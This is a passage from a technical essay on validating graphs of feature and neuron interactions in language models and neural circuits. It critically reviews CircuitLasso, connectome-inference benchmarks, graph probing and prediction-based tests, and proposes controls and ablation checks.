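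The averages also imply that CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on IOI, while EAP made about 12. EAP was therefore the worst method on the Tracr tasks but the best on IOI, the only task taken from research on a real language model. One task isn't enough to show which method is better, but IOI accounts for about 30% of CircuitLasso's total errors.

The paper doesn't report which λ it used on InterpBench or explain how it reduced the block of coefficients between two components to a single edge. Both choices affect the number of edges, so we can't tell whether the accuracy would hold for someone who had to make them without knowing the true wiring.

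The speed advantage also depends on prompt length and on the number of places in the network where CircuitLasso records activations. CircuitLasso's computation grows roughly with the square of that number, while EAP-ig needs extra passes through the network, which take a lot of computation when prompts are long. Yin and colleagues prove that CircuitLasso needs less computation if the prompts are long enough relative to the number of recording places.

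### CircuitLasso on SAE features

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2, with a dictionary of 32,768 features for each of its 12 layers. There is no known circuit here. Their data were 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection that linguists have labelled as acceptable or not. The researchers regressed the features of each layer on those of the previous layer, and the label on the features of the last layer.

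They chose λ by how well the last regression predicted the label on test sentences:

| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Sum of absolute coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.36% | 71.10% | |
| 0.00001 | 95.70% | 72.77% | 9,258 |
| 0.00005 | 85.44% | 72.48% | 1,899 |
| Strongest penalty tried | 70.44% | 69.14% | 0.5 |

They picked a penalty of 0.00001. The next penalty lowered test accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points, or at most about six sentences, although it made the coefficients almost five times smaller in total. Even the strongest penalty, which shrank the coefficients almost to zero, lowered accuracy by less than four points. Test accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how many features should be linked to the label, and it doesn't measure the edges between features at all.

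The chosen model is also not very sparse. About 14% of its coefficients, or roughly 4,600 features, exceed 0.41 in absolute value, though the largest is 12.3.

Some of the paths look sensible. A feature for words ending in "-self" has counterparts in layers 8 to 12, and one in layer 11 narrows the concept to "himself". But Yin and colleagues chose the figure's starting features and their parents because they were easy to interpret, so we can't judge how good a typical edge is from these paths.

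They also identify as spurious an edge from hunger and thirst in layer 11 to "-self" in layer 12. It probably appears because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, such as the CoLA sentence "He said that himself was hungry." The two features fire on different words, but averaging over the sentence puts them in the same sample and creates a correlation, as longer blocks of text did earlier.

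Faithfulness and completeness measure how well the circuit as a whole accounts for the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is how much of the original behaviour remains when only the circuit is active, ideally 1. Completeness is how much remains when the circuit is removed, ideally 0. Ablating features inside GPT-2 gave results comparable to those of SHIFT, an earlier method that selects features by intervention. This is evidence that the selected features matter.

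The test of individual edges is much weaker. Yin and colleagues removed an edge by setting its coefficient to zero in their regression, not by blocking anything in GPT-2. Removing a large but false edge would still change the regression's prediction. The result therefore shows which coefficients the regression depends on, but not whether GPT-2 has corresponding connections.

The last experiment removes gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies (the Bias-in-Bios dataset). In the training data, gender and profession go together, for example because all professors are men and all nurses are women. In the test data they are independent. Yin and colleagues ranked the SAE features of one layer by the size of their weight on the profession label, looked for features related to gender, and set those to zero. They then either kept the classifier or retrained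 it on the remaining features:

| Profession accuracy on balanced test data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Linear probing | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

Linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the same SAE features, beat CircuitLasso by about 13 points on both Gemma models when CircuitLasso wasn't retrained. With retraining, CircuitLasso was ahead on all three models, but by only 1.9 points on the largest. Before retraining, CircuitLasso was about seven to eight times faster than SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features.

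This experiment doesn't test the graph, because it uses no edges between features and could give the same results if all of those edges were wrong. The only edges it uses run from features to the profession label, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them is equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier. They present the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness and attribute the small gain in accuracy to the SAE features, not to circuit learning.

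### Partial correlation on simulated neurons

Neuroscientists have tested partial correlation on larger networks. In the Connectomics Challenge, competitors had to recover the wiring of simulated networks, each with 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 connections. The data imitated calcium imaging, which records a neuron's activity as a slow, noisy change in brightness. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, which was based on partial correlation. The team had 179,500 time points, so they could invert the covariance matrix without a penalty.

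These are averages over four networks, where guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.015:

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial correlation, raw signal | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Plain correlation, filtered signal | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Partial correlation, filtered signal | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Winning entry | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Partial correlation had about twice the AUPRC of plain correlation when both used filtered signals. The filtering smoothed out noise, kept only sudden rises in brightness, and gave less weight to moments when much of the network was active. It mattered even more than the choice of estimator, since partial correlation on unfiltered signals did worse than plain correlation on filtered ones. Similarly, decisions about tokens, thresholds and rare features may matter more for an SAE graph than which estimator is used.

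Partial correlation can't recover the direction of a connection, but this explains only part of the shortfall. On one of the networks, a method that found every connection but no directions would have had an AUPRC of 0.79, compared with 0.40 for the winning entry.

Sutera and colleagues submitted 145 entries and tuned their parameters to increase AUROC on one of the networks. They believe the final version clearly overfits the simulator, and they recommend a simpler version for new data. Repeated tuning on a benchmark like InterpBench could cause the same problem.

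### False edges that more data does not remove

Partial correlation can fail even if we record every neuron. Suppose neuron 1 drives neurons 2 and 3, which have no connection to each other, and all three voltages decay gradually:

dV₁/dt = −V₁ + noise
dV₂/dt = −V₂ + gV₁ + noise
dV₃/dt = −V₃ + gV₁ + noise

The noise is independent and scaled so that V₁ has variance 1. In the long run, V₁ has a covariance of g/2 with each of the others, and V₂ and V₃ have a covariance of g²/2 with each other. Controlling for V₁ removes only (g/2)² = g²/4 of the covariance between V₂ and V₃, leaving a partial correlation of g²/(4 + g²), because both voltages still depend on neuron 1's past activity, which can't be fully inferred from its present voltage.

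At g = 1, this false edge has a strength of 0.20, while the two true edges have strengths of 0.32. At g = 2, the true edges stay at 0.32 but the false one rises to 0.50, so a cut-off would remove the true edges first, however much data we had.

Lin, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Covariance*, found this problem in simulations with 50 recorded neurons and 10 hidden ones. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked true connections above particular kinds of false ones. In one setting, switching from covariance to the precision matrix raised the AUROC for false edges along chains from 0.15 to 0.95. For false edges between neurons with a shared input, it stayed at 0, meaning that every such edge ranked above every true connection. The precision matrix scored no higher than 0.01 on these shared-input edges in any of the five settings.

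The method uses timing by estimating how fast each neuron's voltage changes given the other neurons' voltages at that moment. It then removes indirect links and the effects of hidden neurons. This raised the AUROC for shared-input errors to between 0.65 and 0.95.

Strong feedback causes similar errors. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied circuits whose neurons strongly influence each other in loops. According to a summary from Fiete's laboratory, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), the methods usually infer too many connections, even from a fully recorded system, when their statistical model doesn't match the circuit's behaviour. A second summary, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), describes the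 proposed remedy, which is to suppress the network briefly and record it while it is far from its usual state.

Inference from activity can work very well when the model fits. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* recovered the connections of 1,000 simulated neurons from spike times, misclassifying under 1% of the connections in ideal conditions. Its model of how spikes arise fit the simulation well, but a good fit is much harder to achieve for a real brain or an SAE dictionary.

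Modules in an activity graph can also be misleading, because they don't have to correspond to modules in the wiring. *Higher-Order Synaptic Interactions Coordinate Dynamics in Recurrent Networks* connected 1,200 simulated neurons at random, yet a graph built from their activity had clear structure.

A transformer has no loops within a single forward pass, so the results on feedback don't carry over directly. The shared-input problem has a close equivalent, because attention lets two features respond to the same earlier token. A graph estimated only from features at the current token can miss that common cause, just as controlling for neuron 1's present voltage doesn't control for its past voltage. Adding features from earlier tokens as predictors should help. CircuitLasso uses the order of the layers but loses the order of the tokens when it averages over tokens.

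### The worm's wiring is not the whole answer

The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* is fully mapped, but even this map may not be the right reference for a graph of activity. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*) activated neurons one at a time with light in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 neuron pairs, or 66% of all pairs in the head, and found reliable signal flow in 1,310 of them (6%).

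These signals can travel along any path, so Randi and colleagues also expected responses between neurons that aren't directly wired. They simulated the worm's network from its anatomy and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. Neurons with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but overall agreement was poor, with an R² below zero. Some neurons responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost nothing, and many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

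Part of the reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't fully determine how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Fitting these values in the simulation to the measurements improved the agreement, but the agreement remained poor. Neurons can also signal by releasing chemicals that spread outside the wired connections. Measurements from mutant worms that lacked one form of this signalling matched the anatomy somewhat better.

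The measured signal flow predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. An estimated graph that disagrees with the wiring diagram may therefore be right about the activity, and the diagram may be incomplete. If we compared the graph only with the anatomy, we would count the disagreement as an error.

All of a transformer's computation goes through known weights, so it has no equivalent of chemicals spreading outside the wiring. But a graph of SAE features leaves out a channel, because the SAE's reconstruction misses part of each activation. Features can influence later layers through this missing part, so the weights between features have some of the same limitations as the worm's wiring diagram.

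### How far the results carry over

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that if a method fails on these small networks, it won't give faithful results on large ones. This is reasonable for many failures, but the small gradients could make a method such as EAP look worse than it would on a normal model. Generalizing from a success is even harder, because each network has one circuit for one task. Gupta and colleagues also didn't evaluate SAEs, because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

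The most important difference between InterpBench's networks and a graph of SAE features is the number of possible edges. The IOI network has 6 layers, each with four attention heads and one further block, which makes 30 components and at most 435 pairs. If an estimator falsely joined one pair in a thousand, we would expect less than one false edge in this network. Between two neighbouring GPT-2 layers with 32,768 features each, the same rate would produce about a million. InterpBench is therefore too small to detect false-edge rates that would ruin a graph of SAE features.

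The calibration also doesn't test components that are mostly zero, dictionaries with many near-duplicates, or corpora with many topics, which caused the estimators the most trouble earlier. The results support preferring partial correlation to plain correlation for removing indirect links, and using the known order of computation where possible, but we can't use them to quote a precision or recall for a dictionary.

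A more relevant calibration would plant edges in the real activation data. For example, we could pick two unrelated features and make the second fire on some of the tokens where the first fires, while removing an equal number of its other firings to keep its rate the same. The firing rates, near-duplicates and topics would stay almost unchanged. We could repeat this for different firing rates and strengths, then run the whole procedure from screening to the final graph to see which edges the estimator can find. The test would measure recall for the kinds of edges we planted, but not precision, because we still wouldn't know which of the other edges are false.

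## Whether prediction can validate a graph

Tests on known wiring show which mistakes an estimator tends to make, but not which edges of a particular SAE graph are wrong. Researchers therefore often use prediction as evidence for a graph, reasoning that if it predicts something well, it must have captured something real. There are two kinds of prediction test, with different weaknesses. One uses each unit's neighbours to predict its activation on new text. The other uses the graph to predict something outside it, such as how well the language model handles a text.

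### Predicting activations on new text

In the three-unit chain, unit 2 explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance of unit 1. Unit 3, which isn't a neighbour of unit 1, explains 0.36² = 13%. Replacing the edge 1–2 with 1–3 would therefore make predictions of unit 1 much worse. Keeping 1–2 and adding 1–3 wouldn't change them, because once unit 2 is a predictor, the best coefficient on unit 3 is zero.

The same thing happens when we score the whole graph. Held-out likelihood fits a precision matrix Θ with only the graph's edges, then computes

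½ (log det Θ − tr(SΘ)),

where S is the covariance matrix of new samples. For Gaussian data this is the average log-likelihood per sample, up to a constant. With unlimited data, these graphs fall short of the best possible score by:

| Edges in the graph | Shortfall per sample |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 and 2–3 (the true chain) | 0 |
| All three | 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 0.154 |
| 2–3 only | 0.223 |
| None | 0.446 |

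The complete graph scores the same as the true one, so prediction can reveal a missing edge but not an extra one. With finite data, extra edges do lower the held-out score slightly, because their coefficients fit noise. In the earlier example of 16,384 independent units and 10,000 samples, a penalty of 0.04 gave about 8,500 false edges. The penalty shrinks each of their coefficients to roughly 0.002, and together they lower the score by about 0.04. Leaving out the single edge 1–2 in the chain lowers it by five times as much.

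Edges that come from a hidden cause improve the prediction score. If a hidden cause drives three units so that each pair correlates at 0.36, any two explain 19% of the variance of the third. This holds on any amount of new text from the same source, even though no two of the units are directly linked.

SAE features add two problems. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, predicting "off" every time is right 99.9% of the time, so we have to measure how much the neighbours improve on a prediction made from the feature's firing rate alone. Near-copies of a feature also raise the average score because they predict each other well. The copies of the panic feature in neighbouring GPT-2 layers, for example, explain at least 92% of each other's variance. A graph with only edges between copies could therefore have an excellent average score while leaving out every other relationship.

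### The penalty that predicts best

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's 2006 paper on nodewise regression showed that choosing λ by held-out prediction, which needs no reference graph, selects wrong neighbours even in a very easy case. In their example, one pair of units is correlated and all other units are independent. If λ is set to give the lowest possible prediction error for one unit of the pair, the probability of selecting a wrong neighbourhood approaches 1 as the numbers of samples and units grow.

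The cause is the same shrinkage that can distort BIC. A small λ barely shrinks the true coefficient, and the false neighbours it admits have coefficients too small to worsen prediction much.

Suppose unit 1 correlates at 0.6 with unit 2, and another 1,000 units are independent of both. With 1,000 independent samples, the lasso predicts unit 1 best at a λ of about 0.067. These are approximate averages for that penalty and a slightly larger one:

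| | λ = 0.067 | λ = 0.089 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False neighbours | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error with the lasso's coefficients | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| Prediction error after refitting without a penalty | 0.688 | 0.645 |

The larger penalty removes nearly all the false neighbours and raises the error by only 0.4%, but anyone who picks the penalty with the lowest error will choose the smaller one. This probably explains why cross-validation returned so many false edges in the StARS simulations.

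Refitting the coefficients without a penalty before scoring reverses the ranking, as the last row shows. The false neighbours' coefficients are then large enough to noticeably worsen the score, and the true neighbour's coefficient is no longer shrunk. So it makes sense to score refitted graphs, using whole documents held out from estimation. This helps only with false edges that come from sampling noise, because an edge from a hidden cause will still improve the score after refitting.

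### Graph probing

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, predict how well a language model handles a text from a graph of its neurons, a method they call graph probing. Zheng and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and added several experiments. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through the model and record one layer's hidden state at every token. The "neurons" are the entries of this vector, of which the smallest GPT-2 has 768.
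2. Compute the Pearson correlation of every pair of neurons over the tokens of that text. These correlations are the edge weights, so each text has its own graph.
3. Compute the model's perplexity on the same text. This is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each next token, so lower is better.
4. Train a probe to predict perplexity from the graph on 80% of about 10,000 texts, and test it on the rest.

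Probes trained on the graphs predicted perplexity with an R² of 0.85 to 0.91, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for probes trained on activations. With only the strongest 1% of edges, R² stayed above 0.6. For larger models, with 2.8 to 14 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues used graphs that kept the strongest 1% to 10% of edges. R² ranged from 0.71 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.92 for Pythia-6.9B.

In the 2026 version, probes on the graphs also predicted the time and place associated with what a text mentions, again better than probes on activations. Zheng and colleagues also detected hallucinations (fluent but false answers) with a linear probe on the flattened correlation matrix. A similar probe identified which of ten academic subjects a question came from, and outperformed the activation probe by 9.4% on average.

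None of this tests an interaction graph in the sense used so far. The edges are plain correlations, computed without conditioning on anything, and there are 10,000 graphs per model instead of one. The probes detect how co-activation changes from text to text. A graph estimated from a whole corpus is the same for every text, so it can't predict anything about an individual text unless we combine it with that text's activations.

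The changes can also be small. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs for each of ten subjects, every pair of averages correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with each other and below 0.95 with law. Zheng and colleagues interpret the large common part as a default network, like the one in the human brain. A probe can use the small remaining differences to tell the subjects apart, so its accuracy is little evidence that the common part is correct, and the common part is what one would want to publish as the model's structure.

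Zheng and colleagues also tried to show that the graph matters causally. They defined a neuron's degree as the sum of the absolute values of its correlations and set the highest-degree neurons to zero. In GPT-2, this raised perplexity by a factor of up to 263, far more than removing low-degree neurons did. In the 2026 version, they ran hub ablations on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and took the results as evidence that the models use this topology. In a model that takes images and text, removing the top 1% of neurons by degree hurt object counting more than removing the top 1% by activation, and much more than removing random neurons.

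The comparison with highly active neurons is useful because a neuron might have both a high degree and a large effect just by being very active. But removing a neuron removes everything it does, including its direct effect on the output. The experiments show that high-degree neurons are important, which could be true even if every edge in the graph were misleading.

### Simpler explanations for the accuracy

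Comparing a graph with average activations is less fair than it looks, because the graph contains second moments (averages of products of activations) that the averages leave out. Suppose two neurons average zero in each of two texts, but rise and fall together in one and vary independently in the other. No probe on their average activations can tell the texts apart, even though the neurons are correlated in only one of them. The graph is also much larger, since 768 neurons have 294,528 distinct correlations. Even the strongest 1% comes to about 2,900 numbers per text, compared with 768 averages.

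The gap between 0.9 and 0.4 therefore shows that second moments carry information about perplexity that averages lack, but not that treating them as a graph helps. A better baseline would give the probe each neuron's variance, or a few thousand random entries of the correlation matrix. If random entries did as well as the strongest ones, the finding that 1% of edges is enough would mean that the matrix is highly redundant, not that a few connections matter most.

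Text length is another possible explanation. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context for later tokens. Length also affects the graph. For two unrelated neurons and independent tokens, the chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√t in a text of t tokens, which is 0.063 at 256 tokens and 0.031 at 1,024. This difference is easy to detect when averaged over hundreds of thousands of pairs. Real chance correlations are larger because activations at neighbouring tokens are similar, but they still shrink with length. One unusual token would have a similar effect. If two otherwise unrelated neurons both jump to 20 standard deviations on the first token, their correlation is about 0.61 in the shortest texts and 0.28 in the longest.

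Zheng and colleagues don't report how well length alone predicts perplexity. They found no clear relationship between perplexity and a graph's density, the sum of its absolute correlations. This is evidence against the simplest version of the length explanation, because length should affect density. A trained probe could still separate the effect of length from other influences on density, so I would want to see the length baseline before giving much weight to an R² of 0.9.

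The words themselves could also partly explain why the graphs predict perplexity. Rare words raise perplexity and presumably change which neurons vary together. Zheng and colleagues' results from early training fit this explanation rather well. They probed saved versions of Pythia-160M and found that its graphs already predicted perplexity after 8 training steps, when its average perplexity was about 43,000, compared with 21 at the end of training, after more than 143,000 steps. After 8 steps the model can hardly have learned any language, so its graph must mostly reflect which tokens are in the text, and its perplexity probably does too. Zheng and colleagues instead suggest that the model first forms an informative topology and then builds its language ability on it.

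The same doubt applies to their experiment on matching graphs across models. They ran the same texts through two models and trained a pair of probes to recognise which graphs came from the same text. Scores ranged from 87 to 96 for different models, where 100 is perfect and guessing should score 50. The 2025 version took this as a sign that different models develop similar topologies. However, the test only requires each graph to identify its text, so the probes could score well even if the two models' graphs were completely different.

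There is also some reason to think that the probes don't need to know which neurons connect to which. One version of the probe is a graph neural network, in which each neuron j has a learned vector φⱼ. The simplest such probe replaces the vector of neuron i with Σⱼ aᵢⱼφⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the correlation of neurons i and j, and then averages over all the neurons. The result is

(1/n) Σⱼ sⱼφⱼ, with sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ.

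So the average depends on the graph only through sⱼ, the total of each neuron's correlations. Rearranging the edges without changing these totals would leave the average the same. The probe also takes the maximum over the neurons, which could add information about particular edges. Still, this linear version had an R² of 0.80 to 0.89 on the full graphs of three small models, and adding a nonlinear step raised the range only to 0.85 to 0.89. These figures don't show how much of the accuracy depends on individual edges.

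### Covariance and precision contain the same information

Graph probing uses plain correlations. Testing whether the probe does better with precision matrices wouldn't settle which graph is right. The precision matrix is the inverse of the correlation matrix, so anything that can be computed from one can be computed from the other.

Cavallo and colleagues make this exact for graph filters, which multiply the data by a matrix zero, one, two or more times and add up the results with learned weights. With N units, any filter on the covariance matrix has an equivalent filter on the precision matrix that uses at most N − 1 multiplications, and the same is true in reverse. For the three-unit chain,

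Θ = (Σ² − 3Σ + 2.1504 I) / 0.4096.

A filter that multiplies by the covariance matrix twice reproduces the precision matrix, including the zero between units 1 and 3 (1.08 − 3 × 0.36 = 0). With enough data, a flexible probe can therefore predict equally well using either matrix.

In practice, the two matrices can perform differently for two reasons. First, a small probe can't easily invert a matrix, so it may do better with whichever one already suits the task. Second, keeping only the largest correlations discards weak direct links, while keeping only the largest partial correlations discards strong indirect ones, and the discarded entries can't be recovered from the rest. Comparing pruned graphs is therefore meaningful, but it measures which entries are most useful for predicting the target, and indirect correlations may well be more useful for predicting perplexity.

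In graph probing, the GPT-2 texts average 676 tokens, fewer than the 768 neurons, so many of the covariance matrices have no inverse. Estimating a precision graph for a single text would therefore need a penalty, and choosing that penalty separately for each text could make the graphs depend on text length in another way.

### Graphs learned for a task

Some methods go further and let the task shape the graph. Cavallo and colleagues train a graph neural network and a precision matrix together by minimising

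α × task loss + (1 − α) × graphical lasso loss.

They use two copies of the matrix, one for each loss, and a further penalty keeps the copies close together. One of their tasks is to predict a patient's age from the thickness of 68 regions of the cortex. These are the results for 1,142 people in one study of Alzheimer's disease:

| Method | Nonzero entries | Mean error in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
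| Principal components, no graph | | 5.40 |
| Covariance matrix | | 5.62 |
| Unpenalised precision matrix | 52% | 5.54 |
| Graphical lasso | 17% | 5.66 |
| Learned jointly with the task | 94% | 5.33 |
| Learned jointly, other settings | 33% | 5.36 |

The standard deviations over five runs are between 0.28 and 0.54 years, so none of these differences is convincing. The two jointly learned versions have almost the same error, although one has nearly three times as many nonzero entries. In the sparser version, the share of nonzero entries had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points between runs. Cavallo and colleagues conclude that graphs of different sparsity seem to support the task equally well, so a low error in predicting age can't show which graph is correct. A method without any graph also came within a tenth of a year of the best result.

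Validating a graph by prediction is difficult partly because the rest of the network can make up for changes in the graph. A simple layer of such a network computes σ(XW₀ + ΘXW₁), where X holds the data and W₀ and W₁ are learned weights. Doubling Θ and halving W₁ leaves every prediction the same. So does adding a constant c to the diagonal of Θ and subtracting cW₁ from W₀. These particular changes don't alter which edges are present, but they show that edge strengths can't be interpreted unless something besides the prediction fixes them.

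Cavallo and colleagues' method does this with the graphical lasso loss. They prove that the estimated precision matrix approaches the true one as the number of samples grows, except for a bias due to the task, which more data doesn't remove. Most earlier methods that learn a graph along with a neural network have no such guarantee. One of them, LDS, treats each edge as independently present or absent and learns its probability. A learned graph may not help even with the task it was trained for. When recognising activities from motion sensors, LDS was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for an ordinary network with no graph.

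The task does sometimes improve the graph. Cavallo and colleagues simulated 50 variables with a known precision matrix, rewired 20% of its edges, and generated the target by passing the data along the edges of the rewired graph. Learning the matrix together with the task recovered the edges more accurately than the graphical lasso did alone. But here the target was generated from the graph, or from one very close to it. We don't know whether perplexity or hallucinations depend on the edges in this way.

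The learned edges also depend on which question we ask. On recordings from body-worn sensors, the method found edges between the legs when the task was to distinguish walking, jogging and running. It found only one edge to a leg, from the chest, when the task was to distinguish rowing from two kinds of trunk twist. Both graphs are sensible, and neither is the graph of the human body. (The ordinary graphical lasso gave different graphs for the two sets of activities too, so the change comes partly from the data.)

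### What brain imaging can add

Neuroscientists who record brain activity with functional MRI have no correct graph either. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, compared 239 ways of scoring the connection between two regions. They used recordings of 326 healthy young adults at rest, with the brain divided into 100 regions. Since there was no reference to score against, they ranked the methods on six other criteria:

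- whether connections weaken with distance;
- whether they match the anatomical wiring that diffusion MRI suggests;
- whether they match other maps of similarity between regions, such as gene expression;
- whether they distinguish one person from another across repeated scans;
- whether they predict people's cognition and behaviour;
- whether they are insensitive to head movement.

Precision-based measures had the best overall ranking. They were among the closest to the anatomical wiring and gave the largest effect size for identifying people, above 2.1 compared with about 1.5 for ordinary correlation (0.8 counts as large). Unlike a flexible probe, these criteria use the entries of each matrix largely unchanged, so the choice between covariance and precision can make a real difference.

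This is probably the best evidence of its kind in favour of conditional graphs, because the six criteria can fail for different reasons. They aren't fully independent, though, because nearby regions tend to be alike in many ways, so a measure that mostly reflected distance could do well on several criteria. The absolute agreement with anatomy was also modest. Even the best measures reached an R² of only about 0.25, in a regression that included physical distance as a predictor. The methods' ranking also varied a lot between criteria, so Liu and colleagues advise choosing a measure to suit the research question rather than seeking one that is best overall.

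They also found that precision-based measures have relatively low test–retest reliability, even though they are the best at identifying people. Both can be true of any graph with many edges, because identification combines information from all of them. With 100 regions there are 4,950 possible edges. Suppose 20% of the variance of each edge is specific to the person and the other 80% is noise that changes with every scan. Two scans of the same person then correlate at about 0.2 over all the edges. If the edges are independent, scans of two different people correlate at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The gap is 14 standard deviations, so identification is practically perfect even though a single edge from a single scan is mostly noise.

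A probe adds up weak evidence from thousands of entries, so it can be very accurate even when no individual edge deserves much trust. Real edges are not independent, which narrows the gap between the probe's accuracy and the reliability of individual edges but does not close it. Reporting individual edges therefore requires evidence about those edges, not just an accurate probe.

The criterion on head movement is also relevant to language models. Movement affects the recorded brain signals and may differ between groups of people, so a graph could predict a trait by picking up movement. Brain researchers routinely check for this. Text length is a similar confounder in graph probing, and it is far easier to measure than head movement.

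### Controls for a convincing test

A high R² means little without knowing what a simpler input would have achieved. For probes on one graph per text, these comparisons would separate the main explanations:

| Train the same probe on | What equal accuracy would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Text length and word frequencies | The target needs no activations at all |
| Variances and random entries of the covariance matrix | Second moments matter, but the choice of edges doesn't |
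| A rewired graph in which every unit keeps its degree | Only the number of edges at each unit matters |
| A correlation graph with the same number of edges | Conditioning on the other units adds nothing |
| The graph of an untrained copy of the model | The graph reflects the text, not what the model learned |

To rewire a graph, we pick two edges at random, say a–b and c–d, and replace them with a–d and c–b, unless one of these already exists. After many swaps, each unit has the same number of edges as before but different partners. Each text needs its own random rewiring. If we applied one fixed reshuffling of the neurons to every text, a probe on the flattened matrix would learn the new positions and predict just as well, so the wiring would seem irrelevant.

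For a single graph estimated from a whole corpus, we can keep the activations as the probe's input and use the graph only to decide which units may exchange information. Then we train the same probe with, for example, 99 rewired graphs. If the probe predicts better with the estimated graph than with any of the rewired ones, the p-value is 0.01. This is still a weak test, because almost any graph that captures some real dependence should outperform graphs that pair units at random. Outperforming the correlation graph is much harder.

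The graphs in that comparison must have equal density. Suppose a unit correlates at 0.6 with feature A, at 0.59 with a near-copy of A, and at 0.5 with an unrelated feature B. A and its copy correlate at 0.99. If each graph may have two edges at this unit, the correlation graph links the unit to A and its copy, which together explain 36% of its variance. A conditional graph that links it to A and B explains 61%. With three edges each, both graphs explain 61%. So when the number of edges is limited, a graph can predict better by leaving out redundant links, which is one of the main things we want from it.

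The conditional graph predicted better because it included a more informative set of neighbours, but replacing A with its copy would have made almost no difference. Better prediction at equal density can therefore support the claim that a graph summarises the dependence efficiently, but it can't show which of several nearly equivalent summaries is the true one.

### What prediction is good for

Some applications need only good predictions. If a probe on correlations detects hallucinations better than a probe on activations, an engineer can use it whether or not the edges are direct. Similarly, CircuitLasso's debiasing test improved a classifier without using any edges between features. Such results justify using the tool for that job, provided that it also beats alternatives that need similar compute when tested on new data.

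Prediction is also a good way to reject graphs. If unit 1 has no neighbours in a graph, no other unit should help to predict it. We can check this on new documents by predicting each unit from its neighbours and correlating the residual with all the other units. Any clear correlation means that the graph is missing an edge, or at least that the neighbours don't account for the dependence as the graph implies. The AND rule missed unit 1's links to the twin features because each twin masked the other. This check would have revealed the error, because unit 1 would still correlate at about 0.6 with either twin.

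Testing on a different corpus can also reject some false edges. Suppose a graph joins units 1 and 3 of the chain directly and leaves out unit 2. On similar text, unit 1 helps predict unit 3. In a corpus where units 1 and 2 are unrelated but unit 2 drives unit 3 as before, predicting unit 3 from unit 1 with the old coefficient of 0.36 gives an error of 1.13, compared with 1 for ignoring unit 1, while unit 2 predicts unit 3 as well as before. An indirect edge fails when any step along the path changes, so it should fail more often on new kinds of text than a direct one. But a direct link can also change between corpora, and an edge from a hidden cause will pass the test as long as that cause is active in both.

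## Testing edges by changing activations

Prediction tests often can't reveal that an edge comes from a hidden cause. In an artificial network, we can check the edge more directly by changing one unit, rerunning the model and seeing whether the unit's supposed neighbour responds. Neuroscientists can rarely do this, although Randi and colleagues did it in worms.

### Features in the same layer

This check doesn't work within a layer, where no feature acts on another and every edge comes from common causes or the dictionary.

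Someone who tries the check anyway may still see a response. If we subtract feature i's contribution (its activation zᵢ times its direction dᵢ) from the activation vector and run the SAE again, feature j's value before the function σ changes by −zᵢ(wⱼ · dᵢ), where wⱼ is row j of the SAE's matrix W. This change comes from the overlap between two of the SAE's own vectors, not from any computation in the language model.

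We can, however, test whether two features combine in their effect on the model's output. Let E be the drop in some output score when we ablate one or more features. The interaction between A and B is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

Suppose A and B both have an activation of 1, and the output depends on them in one of three ways:

| Output | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
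| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both needed: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

When either feature is enough, removing just one has no effect, so single ablations would suggest that neither matters.

The interaction also depends on how we score the output. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 4 logits (the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities), and A and B each contribute 2. The interaction is zero on the logit scale. But the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a lead of m, so removing one feature raises the loss by 0.11 and removing both raises it by 0.67, about three times the sum of the single effects.

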